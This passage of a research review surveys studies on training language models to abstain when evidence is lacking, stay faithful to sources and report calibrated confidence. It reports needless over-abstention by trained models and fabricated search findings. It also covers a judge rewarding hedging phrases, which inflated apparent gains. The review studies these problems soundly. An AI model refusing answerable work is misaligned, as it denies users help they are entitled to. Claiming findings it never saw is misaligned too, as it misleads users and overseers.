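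Zahraei and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect by repeating Tülu 3 8B's DPO stage with 1,119 new pairs, in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of an opposing source. The resulting model had a gap of 10.7 points, about half the standard DPO model's 21.6 points under the same prompt. But before any DPO, the model had a gap of only 6.3 points, and it summarised 88.4% of opposing sources faithfully, compared with 86.7% after the new training. The experiment therefore shows that different preference data avoids most of the damage, but not that it makes the model more faithful than it was before DPO. The researchers did not test whether the new model was less safe.

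### Balancing over-answering and over-abstention

A reward that discourages unsupported answers can also discourage correct ones. Wei and colleagues measured this by varying the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. If the reward for abstaining is r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above (1 + r)/2. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with documents. Some percentages are calculated from the published scores.

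| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays when p is above | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (right-or-wrong) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Together, the first two steps away from the right-or-wrong reward reduced wrong answers by 20 points and correct ones by less than 4. The last step reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct ones by 6.1. Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral reward because it gives the highest score when they subtract wrong answers from correct ones. Like the neutral reward itself, that score lets one wrong answer cancel one correct answer. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, the +0.5 reward would score 3.1 and the neutral one −1.6. The best reward therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer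 does.

The share of correct answers lost also depends on the difficulty of the task. On MuSiQue's multi-hop questions with documents, the right-or-wrong reward produced 26.1% correct answers and 73.7% wrong ones, while TruthRL's three-valued reward produced 15.0% and 15.9%. TruthRL avoided most of the errors but also lost over 40% of the correct answers.

Training on fixed labels can cause far more needless abstention. On GSM8K, the model trained with R-Tuning abstained on 91.3% of problems, although it had solved 83.0% before that training. The same model trained with TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Rewarding correct answers while teaching a model to abstain helps it keep answering when it can. For grounded tasks, Zhang and colleagues' paired contexts also help prevent a model from refusing a whole type of question.

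When the source contains an answer that the model treats as false, the model can report the claim and add a separate note disputing it, instead of repeating the error or refusing. Gemma-3-27B did this for 24.4% of the opposing documents on safety topics. An instruction meant to improve fidelity can suppress such notes. When Zahraei and colleagues told Gemma-3-12B to add no knowledge or opinion of its own, it stopped writing them, and its faithfulness on social topics fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. A reward for source fidelity should therefore accept clearly separated corrections and penalise only changes to the source's claims.

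## Tests outside the training conditions

A model can pass a test of restraint either by assessing the evidence or by responding to familiar features of the questions. Some of Kumar's models relied on empty evidence fields, and some of Zhang and colleagues' copies relied on the kind of question. *From Evidence to Judgment* tested its trained models only on prompts they had trained on. Tests that change the subject, the prompt or the conversation give a better indication of what a model has learned.

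### Forecasts that no evidence can support

Pranav Aggarwal's *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* contains the most detailed test of this kind. In a typical prompt, the model is an analyst's assistant, and a client asks whether a stock will close higher in ten trading days. The model can give a probability, run a web search that returns nothing later than the current date, or decline because nobody can know. Declining is the right choice, since short-term price movements are close to a coin toss.

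The answers to these questions, such as a future stock price, are unpredictable in principle, so no document could contain them, whereas the name of the 1937 treaty is missing evidence that another document could supply. The study therefore tests a behavior related to source fidelity but distinct from it.

Twelve frontier models (the leading general models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8) were tested on 40 of these cases. Given only the question, they committed to a forecast 6.5% of the time. Adding two prices raised this to 14.8%, and adding a professional-looking panel of market indicators raised it to 54.0%. The forecasts were less accurate than always answering "50%". Their Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better) was 0.281, compared with 0.250 for always answering "50%".

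A separate experiment on 24 events tested whether the models were responding to the panel's information or to its appearance. They committed 24.5% of the time with a short panel of real figures and 37.6% with a full one. When Aggarwal replaced every number on the full panel with values from a different date, keeping only the asset's name, they still committed 36.8% of the time. He concludes that the models respond to the panel's appearance. This conclusion rests mostly on three Claude models, whose combined rate rose from 1.4% with the short panel to 40.3% with the full panel, whether its figures were real or replaced. Four of the other models never committed in this experiment, and three nearly always did.

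The models could read the panels. Aggarwal also asked questions that could be answered from the panels, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6, and the twelve models declined none of these 864 questions and made one error in 859 answers. They could also recognise an unpredictable question when asked. An instruction to decide first whether the question was knowable reduced commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%. Yin's untrained baseline similarly caught flawed claims when asked to evaluate them but not when told to act on them.

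### A small model trained on dice and coins

Aggarwal then used SFT to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 540 synthetic cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unknowable cases came with a detailed but useless data panel. Each of these had a counterpart whose panel did determine the answer, so the model couldn't fit the examples by declining to answer whenever it saw a panel. The table shows how often the model committed to an answer on the original 40 cases.

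| What the model sees | Twelve frontier models | Trained 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 6.5% | 0% |
| Two prices | 14.8% | 0% |
| Full panel | 54.0% | 0% |
| Full panel for a different asset | 3.5% | 0% |

With 40 cases, these zeros are compatible with a true rate of up to 8.8%. When given two prices, the model called the search tool instead of declining in 27 of 40 cases, although no search could help.

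The study reports no results for the untrained 3B model, so it is unclear how much of this restraint came from the training. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no such training, committed to an answer on none of the crypto, sports and weather questions in another part of the study. An earlier version of the 3B model gives better evidence that the training data mattered. It declined reliably in most tests but failed when the prompt offered a search tool. Only 9.0% of its training data had combined a tool with a useless panel. Raising that share to 25.5% and making the panels look more professional fixed the problem. The failure is also a reason for caution, because the earlier version had apparently learned to decline only in the kinds of prompt it had seen often enough.

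The final version transferred to three new subjects: cryptocurrency prices, sports fixtures and rain ten days ahead. Aggarwal trained it six times, and Youden's J ranged from 62 to 100 for crypto, 83 to 100 for sports and 75 to 100 for weather. None of the six trained models declined an answerable question. The weather result deserves the least weight because the panels included a rain probability from a real forecasting model, which may be reasonable to repeat.

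The sports test used the same question template as 24 training cases, so it was not entirely new. Aggarwal removed those cases and trained four more copies, which still scored 83 to 100 on sports. But the lowest J on crypto fell from 62 to 46. A small change to the training data, or chance variation between runs, could therefore noticeably weaken the behaviour elsewhere.

Grammar offered the model another shortcut. Every unknowable question in the three new subjects was about the future and contained the word "will", while the answerable ones were about the present. A model that declined anything in the future tense would have scored a perfect J. Aggarwal tested this with 240 further questions, including:

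- 48 answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour.
- 54 unknowable questions about the present, such as whether a die that someone has rolled and covered shows at least a 6.

The trained model declined none of the 48 questions like the one about the alarm and all 54 like the one about the die. A rule based on tense would have done the opposite, so the model was not following one.

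Of the 54 questions about the present, 39 concerned facts that existed but were hidden, so the model did decline some questions whose only problem was missing information. However, words such as "hidden" and "covered" often indicated that information was missing, as the redaction marks did in Şenol and colleagues' documents. An ordinary contract that omits a notice period contains no such signal.

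### When the response format changed

The behaviour partly broke down with a stricter response format. The trained models had to choose between forecasting, searching and declining, then enter their decision and a probability in fixed fields, with no place for reasoning. They wrote almost no reasoning, whereas they always reasoned when invited to.

Results then varied greatly between training runs. One run had J scores of 83, 100 and 88 on the three subjects, and another scored zero on all three. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. Most failures were pointless calls to the search tool rather than forecasts. The seven models trained on all 540 cases (six separate runs and a preference-trained continuation of one) committed on only 3.6% of crypto questions, none of the sports questions and 0.6% of weather questions. With the same prompt, the frontier models committed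 on 34.7%, 36.8% and 55.7%.

The worst result came from one of the four copies trained without the sports cases. It chose to answer all 48 crypto and weather questions and gave a definite probability each time. Another of the four also chose to answer all 48 but gave no probabilities, and a third chose to answer 12. A developer can't infer from one successful run that another run with the same training setup will behave the same way.

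Aggarwal concludes that the behaviour holds exactly when the model has room to reason. That fits much of the data, but the original 40 cases are hard to reconcile with it. The trained model committed on none of them, even though their prompt also used fixed fields, offered the same three choices, and put its one-sentence reasoning field *after* the decision. A model writes its response in order, so a reason written afterwards can't have helped it decide. The questions also differed between the tests, as Aggarwal acknowledges, so the format may not be the only cause. Running the same questions with the reasoning field before the decision, after it, and left out would help show how much the format matters.

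### New subjects and question types

Other attempts to transfer abstention between subjects have had mixed results. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, and then tested them on questions from SQuAD 2.0, the 2018 reading test. One TimeQA question asks for Anna Karina's spouse from 1966 to 1967, when she was already divorced. The table shows how many times the models abstained.

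| Model | Unanswerable questions (1,531) | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| 1.5B, SFT | 1,052 | 665 |
| 1.5B, SFT then RL | 11 | 4 |
| 7B, untrained | 193 | 19 |
| 7B, SFT | 1,062 | 330 |

The 7B model's results are more encouraging than Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that abstention is difficult to generalise. SFT on one kind of question made its abstentions more selective on another. It correctly abstained on 69% of the unanswerable questions, up from 13%, but also wrongly abstained on 311 more answerable ones. The test must have had at least 1,047 answerable questions, because the untrained 1.5B model abstained on that many, so the 7B model's J rose by at least 27 points.

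RL nearly eliminated abstention in the 1.5B model, but the rewards may explain this better than the change of subject. A correct answer earned up to 2 points and a correct abstention only 1, and just 12.4% of the questions in the easier version of TimeQA had no answer. Both favored guessing. The RL model also avoided abstaining on the harder version of TimeQA, so it was already failing on the subject it had trained on. When Zhou and colleagues raised the unanswerable share to 50%, the model abstained on every question.

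Transfer may be even harder for closed-book questions. In one experiment in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), training a model to refuse questions about some attributes did not make it refuse questions about others. This is plausible because a model may have learned one kind of fact and not another.

Developers' own tests of transfer can also miss over-abstention. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain and reports that the behaviour carried over to subjects it had not been trained on, including Carnatic music. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this model and two from Trust-Align on an independent benchmark of 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. Of these, 700 are answerable, and the 300 unanswerable ones concern features added to the game after the date of the supplied wiki pages.

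All three trained models abstained on more of the unanswerable questions than their base models did, but they also attempted fewer of the answerable ones. Trust-Align's 3B model abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, which gives it a J of about 33. On the same benchmark, Qwen3-4B, which had no training aimed at abstention, has a J of 48, and Gemma 4 31B has a J of 79.

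The benchmark's rules may have put the trained models at a slight disadvantage, since Thakur and colleagues accept answers from memory as well as from the retrieved pages, and Trust-Align teaches models to rely on the documents. But the search returned the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so missing passages can't explain most of the 56% on which the 3B model abstained. Training had made the model more cautious on unfamiliar material, but not good at judging when caution was needed.

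### A failed attempt to train general habits

Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried to teach models of 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters broader habits, such as acknowledging uncertainty and checking their own work. Larger models wrote the training examples in four stages, including a critique and a final version meant to be honest about uncertainty. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on 1,085 examples, at first seemed to gain 33.9 points on a test of awareness of uncertainty and 15.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test. Both gains disappeared when Sadasivan rechecked them before publication.

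The awareness gain came from inconsistent grading. The judge had counted hedging phrases as evidence of good judgement even when the model used them inappropriately. With identical grading prompts, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the original scored 12.39.

The programming gain came from limiting responses to 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the original model's score rose from 14.6% to 36.0%, while the trained model's fell from 29.9% to 28.0%. Sadasivan blames the trained model's long reasoning for the error, but these figures suggest that the short limit had mostly cut off the original model's programs.

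Further tests showed that the models had learned the style of their training examples. The trained model learned to write phrases such as "let me reconsider", but when someone pointed out a mistake, it made the correction 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the original model. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained in the same way wrote essays about programming when asked for programs, because 89% of its training responses were essays. After training on French cooking, Gemma 4 E2B included 37.9% of the facts a good answer needed, down from 45.2%, even though its training examples contained the right facts.

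Two attempts to change behaviour without retraining also failed. One weakened selected attention heads, parts of the network that move information between words. The other used the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer was correct, so that the system could add a warning to doubtful answers. In cross-validation on 100 prompts, the predictor's AUC (the chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one) was 0.683. On 193 new prompts on the same subject, it was 0.516, barely better than guessing.

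These failures don't rule out small models learning restraint. OCC-RAG-0.6B refused unanswerable questions far more often than Qwen3-0.6B, which shares its pretrained base. The training examples probably explain the different results. Sadasivan's had the same warm openings, headings and hedges whatever their content, so a model could fit them largely by copying the style. Aggarwal and Zhang and colleagues paired cases that had sufficient evidence with similar cases that didn't, which makes style a much less useful guide. Sadasivan also gave the models no source documents, so the study doesn't test whether they can notice that a passage lacks an answer.

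### Failures in larger untuned models

Larger models without targeted training also fail when the context or conversation changes. Among 20 open models tested on the Minecraft benchmark, larger ones answered more accurately (rank correlation 0.60), but size had no significant association with correct abstention (−0.24, p = 0.31). When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3-32B with thinking on replied that no such item existed and that it would provide zero points. The armor gives four points, but the retrieved pages predated it. The reply would mislead a reader even though the model did not claim to have found the answer.

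More searching often made such errors more likely. After one search that returned five passages, models correctly abstained on 56.4% of unanswerable questions on average. When they could request up to two more rounds of searching, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than a point. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B first declined a question about an unfamiliar creature called the Sulfur Cube. After further searches, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used it to answer. Retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also reduced correct abstentions.

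These results suggest that long documents will be difficult, because they contain more material that resembles an answer. But ten passages of about 1,500 characters each fill only a few pages. None of the transfer tests described here evaluated a trained model on a question about something missing from a document as long as a 300-page contract.

Search tools that refuse a request create a related problem. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), Search-R1, a model trained by RL to use a search engine, abstained less than 1% of the time after such refusals. In 72% of the cases where it then answered wrongly, its reasoning reported a finding it had never seen. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, was no more likely than Claude Sonnet 5.5 to respect the refusal.

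Earlier turns in a conversation can also change whether a model abstains. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) placed the same final question after conversations of different lengths. GPT-4o-mini abstained less well when the earlier questions had all been answerable, but its abstention stayed stable or improved slightly when they had all been unanswerable.

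Tests of a trained model should include conversations in which the assistant has already made a confident statement or the user insists on a claim. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered a Gemma model's abstention by 31.9 percentage points when the evidence was neutral. A user who insisted on a claim instead raised gpt-oss's abstention by 41.3 points, but the user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and the scoring counted a reply that it could not do so as an abstention. These experiments used untuned models, so they don't show how well training would hold up under these conditions.

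### Later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a restrained model again for another purpose can weaken its restraint. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that SFT on HotpotQA made a model much less honest about questions outside its knowledge. Training it on honesty examples then recovered much of the loss in only 60 weight updates. The paper argues that the model was still aware of what it didn't know, but SFT had impaired its ability to say so.

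This suggests that honesty is easy to lose and fairly easy to restore, but the experiment tested closed-book knowledge. Şenol and colleagues found only a weak association between restraint about memorised facts and restraint about supplied documents, so the same recovery might not occur in grounded tasks.

Some grounded experiments suggest a similar risk. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with RL on answerable questions alone, after which it almost never abstained. Preference training made Tülu 3 less faithful to sources that contradicted its existing knowledge. However, any tendency these models initially had to abstain or follow their sources came from general training. A direct test would be to train a model to abstain when its documents lack the answer, then train it on an unrelated task and check whether it still abstains.

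Including some abstention examples in the later training might prevent much of the damage. Song and colleagues' mixture of answerable and unanswerable problems worked for three of their four models. But they trained the models on both kinds of problem together, so the study doesn't show whether such a mixture would protect a behaviour learned earlier.

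## Evidence from inside the models

Targeted training could teach a model to detect missing support, or it could get the model to act on an ability it already has. Without that training, Yin's model usually caught flawed claims when asked to evaluate them but acted on them when told to act, so linking detection to behaviour seems to have been enough in that case. The distinction affects how much size matters. A little training may be enough to make a small model abstain if it can already detect that evidence is missing. Otherwise, training has to teach it to detect the gap, and the model may be too small to learn that.

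### Reading and changing activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state or activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts something from one hidden state h. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

A researcher looks for a signal of missing evidence by running the model on passages that do and don't answer a question, fitting the weights w and b on some of the passages, and testing the probe on the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses linear probes because they are simple enough to read what a hidden state encodes instead of learning the task themselves. Probes are usually scored by AUROC (the same ranking measure as Sadasivan's AUC), which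 is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that even a simple probe for correct answers can succeed merely by detecting hard questions. Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question rules this out.

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Many of these directions, called features, are active when the text involves something a person can recognise, such as a particular topic.

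Neither tool shows that the model uses the information the researcher has found. A hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the output, so *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) warns against reading too much into probes without interventions. Two such interventions are steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs, and ablation, which removes the part of the state along that direction. If the response changes as predicted, the direction can at least influence behaviour.

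### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Early evidence on self-knowledge came from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. The models did this well, and the ability partly carried over to new tasks, though the probabilities were poorly calibrated there. Self-knowledge therefore appeared to improve with both size and training.

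Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the internal basis of such knowledge in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, they found one feature that was active on known names, such as LeBron James, and another that was active on unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown. Both features showed this pattern for all four kinds of entity.

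These features came from the base model, but they also affected its chat version. Steering the 2-billion-parameter chat model with the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced its refusals. Steering with the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism from pretraining.

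The removal experiment is better evidence than the steering experiment that the model normally uses this direction. The steering vectors were about twice as large as a typical hidden state, so that experiment tested the effect of an unusually strong signal. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". Asked the same thing as an assistant in the chat format, it said it could not find a record of him. The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any conversation with a user. Only a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates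 the "known answer" features that suppress them. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

This circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. A familiar subject might cause the same mistake in a grounded task, if recognising the Endangered Species Act made a model more likely to name the treaty. Lindsey and colleagues did not test questions about supplied documents.

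Their account of the circuit is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be quite strong. The tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Chat training may create some features too. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) learned one shared dictionary of features for a base model and its chat version. The features specific to the chat model included one for requests with missing information and one for information the model cannot access. These could be new detectors or new links between older signals and the decision to abstain. In Claude, recognition of Michael Jordan presumably comes from pretraining and the default refusal from later training, so later training may have created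 part of the circuit and connected it to features that already existed.

### Missing evidence in a passage

Source fidelity depends on noticing that a passage lacks an answer, which is a different skill from recognising a name. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for this signal in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. They calculated a direction by subtracting one average hidden state from another:

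v = mean(h for unanswerable questions) − mean(h for answerable questions)

They did this at many layers and token positions, then kept the direction that most increased the probability of the response "unanswerable" when added to the hidden state. They classified a new question by measuring how far its hidden state lay along that direction.

The direction reached an average macro-F1 of 83.7% in Llama and 82.4% in Gemma on the dataset it came from. This was better than the models' own responses, even with an instruction to abstain. The models therefore contained information about missing evidence that their responses did not fully reflect. A trained probe did slightly better on its own dataset, but it detected 30.2% fewer of the unanswerable questions on unfamiliar datasets, while the direction detected 7.4% fewer.

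Adding the direction strongly enough made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and ablating it pushed them to answer even when the passage was insufficient. But this is only partly independent confirmation, because Lavi and colleagues had chosen the direction for its effect on the word "unanswerable". They also read the hidden state just before the response began, so the direction may partly represent the decision to abstain. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so the study can't show whether the signal existed before that training.

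In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) checked whether such a signal is more than a response to particular words. They trained probes on one dataset, SQuAD 2.0 or MuSiQue, and tested them on the other, in six instruction-tuned models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. Each MuSiQue question appeared twice, once with all the necessary passages and once with one of them replaced by a similar passage. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.48 on these pairs, about the same as guessing.

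Word frequencies were much more predictive for questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. The same kind of classifier scored 0.94 on this dataset because the answerable questions came from a different source. A high probe score on the dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises the limits of human knowledge.

Kamiński and colleagues also tried using the signal without retraining the models. When a probe detected missing information, their system made the model abstain or ask a clarifying question. On single questions, this worked better than ordinary generation but worse than a one-line instruction to abstain. In conversations that revealed a task step by step, the system's success rate was within 0.08 of its rate with the true labels, but it did not reliably beat ordinary generation. The researchers conclude that the remaining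 problem was mostly how the models used the clarifications they received.

### Training a model to report uncertainty

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer a possible reason why models report confidence so badly. They found linear signals for calibration and for stated confidence, but the two were orthogonal, so changing one does not change the other. In that case, a probe can read a useful signal that has little influence on what the model reports.

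*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tests whether training can make that connection. Its hypothesis is that models already contain structure for weak self-evaluation, and that later training routes it into confidence reports and decisions. The paper derives four predictions:

1. A model's self-evaluation should track its uncertainty even before training on the task.
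2. Training on one way of expressing uncertainty should improve another.
3. After training, a linear probe should recover more information about uncertainty from the hidden states in which the model reports its confidence.
4. Interventions on the relevant directions should change the model's self-evaluation.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and two tasks. In the Explicit Confidence Task, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare this with how evenly it spreads probability over the answer options in a separate run. In the Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer a question or defer. The game comes from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025). In that study, models' decisions to answer usually tracked their uncertainty more closely than their stated confidence did, after controlling for surface signs of difficulty.

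The results supported all four predictions. The pretrained model's stated confidence already matched its uncertainty better than chance, and both instruction tuning and LoRA fine-tuning improved the match. Training on the Delegate Game also improved stated confidence. This transfer is the best behavioural evidence for a shared signal, because the game's only labels were "answer" and "delegate", which gave the model no confidence ratings to copy. The hidden states behind the model's reports came to contain more information about its uncertainty, and intervening on them changed its reported confidence with little effect on the accuracy of its answers.

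A companion paper, *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, found that the same directions carried over between datasets and between the two tasks in a much larger model. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated, but ablating them had a weaker and more selective effect, probably because the model can reach the same decision in other ways.

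In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the benefits of fine-tuning carried over to new subjects but not from one kind of confidence task to another, and training on several tasks only partly solved this. Whether training creates a new internal state or connects to an existing one may depend on the task. According to *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state its confidence sharpened an existing structure, whereas training it to mark uncertain points in its reasoning required a new internal state.

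Even a perfect connection to uncertainty would miss confident mistakes. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They compared the predictions with accuracy (the probability the model gives to the correct option) and with consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when all options are equally likely. If a model gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is about 0.88, but its accuracy is 0.01 if the favoured option is wrong.

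The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, though the method of measuring confidence also changed. On questions unlike the training data, however, the trained models' confidence mostly tracked how consistent their answers were. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and learned to track accuracy later and only for questions similar to the training data. This fits the idea that training first connects confidence to an existing signal of consistency, then teaches the model something new that applies only to similar questions. A model that always named the treaty as the Bald Eagle Protection Act would be highly consistent, so the consistency signal would not stop it from giving that answer.

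### When several sources are combined

Training can teach a model to act on an internal signal only if that signal exists. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) describe a case where it may not. They gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention. One source backed its estimate with a plausible method but impossible statistics. In one version, a survey of 2,400 customers gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97–75.03%. That interval is 0.06 points wide, while an ordinary one for a sample of that size would be about 3.5 points wide.

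The models identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time when they reviewed this claim alone, but they rarely acted on that flaw when they had to combine the four sources into one estimate. Pradhan and Goley measured a source's influence as (estimate − consensus) / (source's value − consensus). In one example, the consensus was about 82% and the suspicious source claimed 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed that the interval was too narrow but still estimated 52–55%, which gives the source an influence of 0.82 to 0.91. Across models and subjects, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

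To find out why, the researchers trained probes on Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B to separate valid from impossible statistics, then tested the probes on a different subject. With one source, the average scores were 0.87 and 0.88. With four sources, they fell to 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. A nonlinear probe did no better. If the model does not work out that the numbers are invalid, fine-tuning must teach it to do the check, because there is no existing signal to connect to its answers.

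The probe results are less conclusive than those averages suggest. The researchers counted a probe as successful even if it ranked the claims in reverse, and probes trained on the public-health claims ranked the other subjects' claims exactly backwards. A general signal for invalid numbers should not change direction between subjects, so the single-source probes may have detected something narrower. The probes also read only the last token of the prompt or the point just after the reasoning, so they could have missed a signal elsewhere. Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that they might also have missed a nonlinear signal.

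Their prompting experiment, which gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make, also suggests that some ability remains. The next table shows the source's influence before and after the checklist was added. The later figures are calculated from the reported changes.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
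| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. But the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, by 0.18 or more in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. So at least some models can use the distinction between valid and impossible statistics when several sources are present, if they are told what to check.

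Kamiński and colleagues' probes worked on MuSiQue, where the evidence is spread over several passages, so combining sources doesn't always destroy a signal either. Noticing that a passage is missing may be easier than checking whether a confidence interval fits a sample size, which requires a calculation.

### Signals in small and large models

Model size made little consistent difference to how well probes could read the signal for missing passages. When Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on SQuAD 2.0 and tested them on MuSiQue, the probes scored 0.88 on both the 9 and 27 billion parameter Qwen models, and 0.89 and 0.90 on the 12 and 31 billion parameter Gemma models. When they trained on MuSiQue and tested on SQuAD 2.0, the score was lower for the larger Qwen than the smaller one (0.77 compared with 0.81) but higher for the larger Gemma (0.90 compared with 0.83). This evidence on size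 comes from only two pairs of models, and none of the six models in the comparison had fewer than 8 billion parameters.

Signals about whether an answer will be correct depend more on model size. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a probe that predicted success on mathematics problems was better calibrated in larger models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) also found that larger Qwen models were better at judging whether they knew an answer, but training improved this ability at every size. The paper measures it with d′, which is zero if a model claims to know the answer equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. A trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen had the highest score in the study, 1.02, beating proprietary models that answered far more questions correctly. That score still corresponds to claiming to know the answer for roughly 70% of the questions a model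 gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong.

Size is therefore unlikely to much limit how well a model can learn to notice a missing passage, at least from 8 billion parameters upwards. This conclusion does not extend to checks that need a calculation, for which the probes found no usable signal even at 32 billion parameters. Yin's trained model refused flawed claims with almost no active checking, which suggests that better refusal alone would not teach a model to do these checks. Pradhan and Goley propose training on material whose premises are sometimes invalid, so that a model has to verify them.

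## What targeted training costs compared with a larger model

If a small model can already detect missing evidence, teaching it to abstain should cost much less than building a larger model. How much less depends on which costs the comparison includes. "More efficient" can refer to any of these:

- pretraining compute, the calculations that produce the base model
- fine-tuning compute, the calculations that change its behaviour
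- data preparation, which includes writing, labelling and checking the examples
- running cost, the calculations for each answer, which continue for as long as anyone uses the model

### Compute for OCC-RAG

Two rules of thumb convert a model's size into arithmetic operations. For each token it reads or writes, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so running it takes about 2 × parameters × tokens. Training also has to work out how to adjust every weight, which brings the total to about 6 × parameters × tokens. (LoRA leaves most weights fixed and needs closer to 4 × parameters × tokens, so it saves more memory than arithmetic.)

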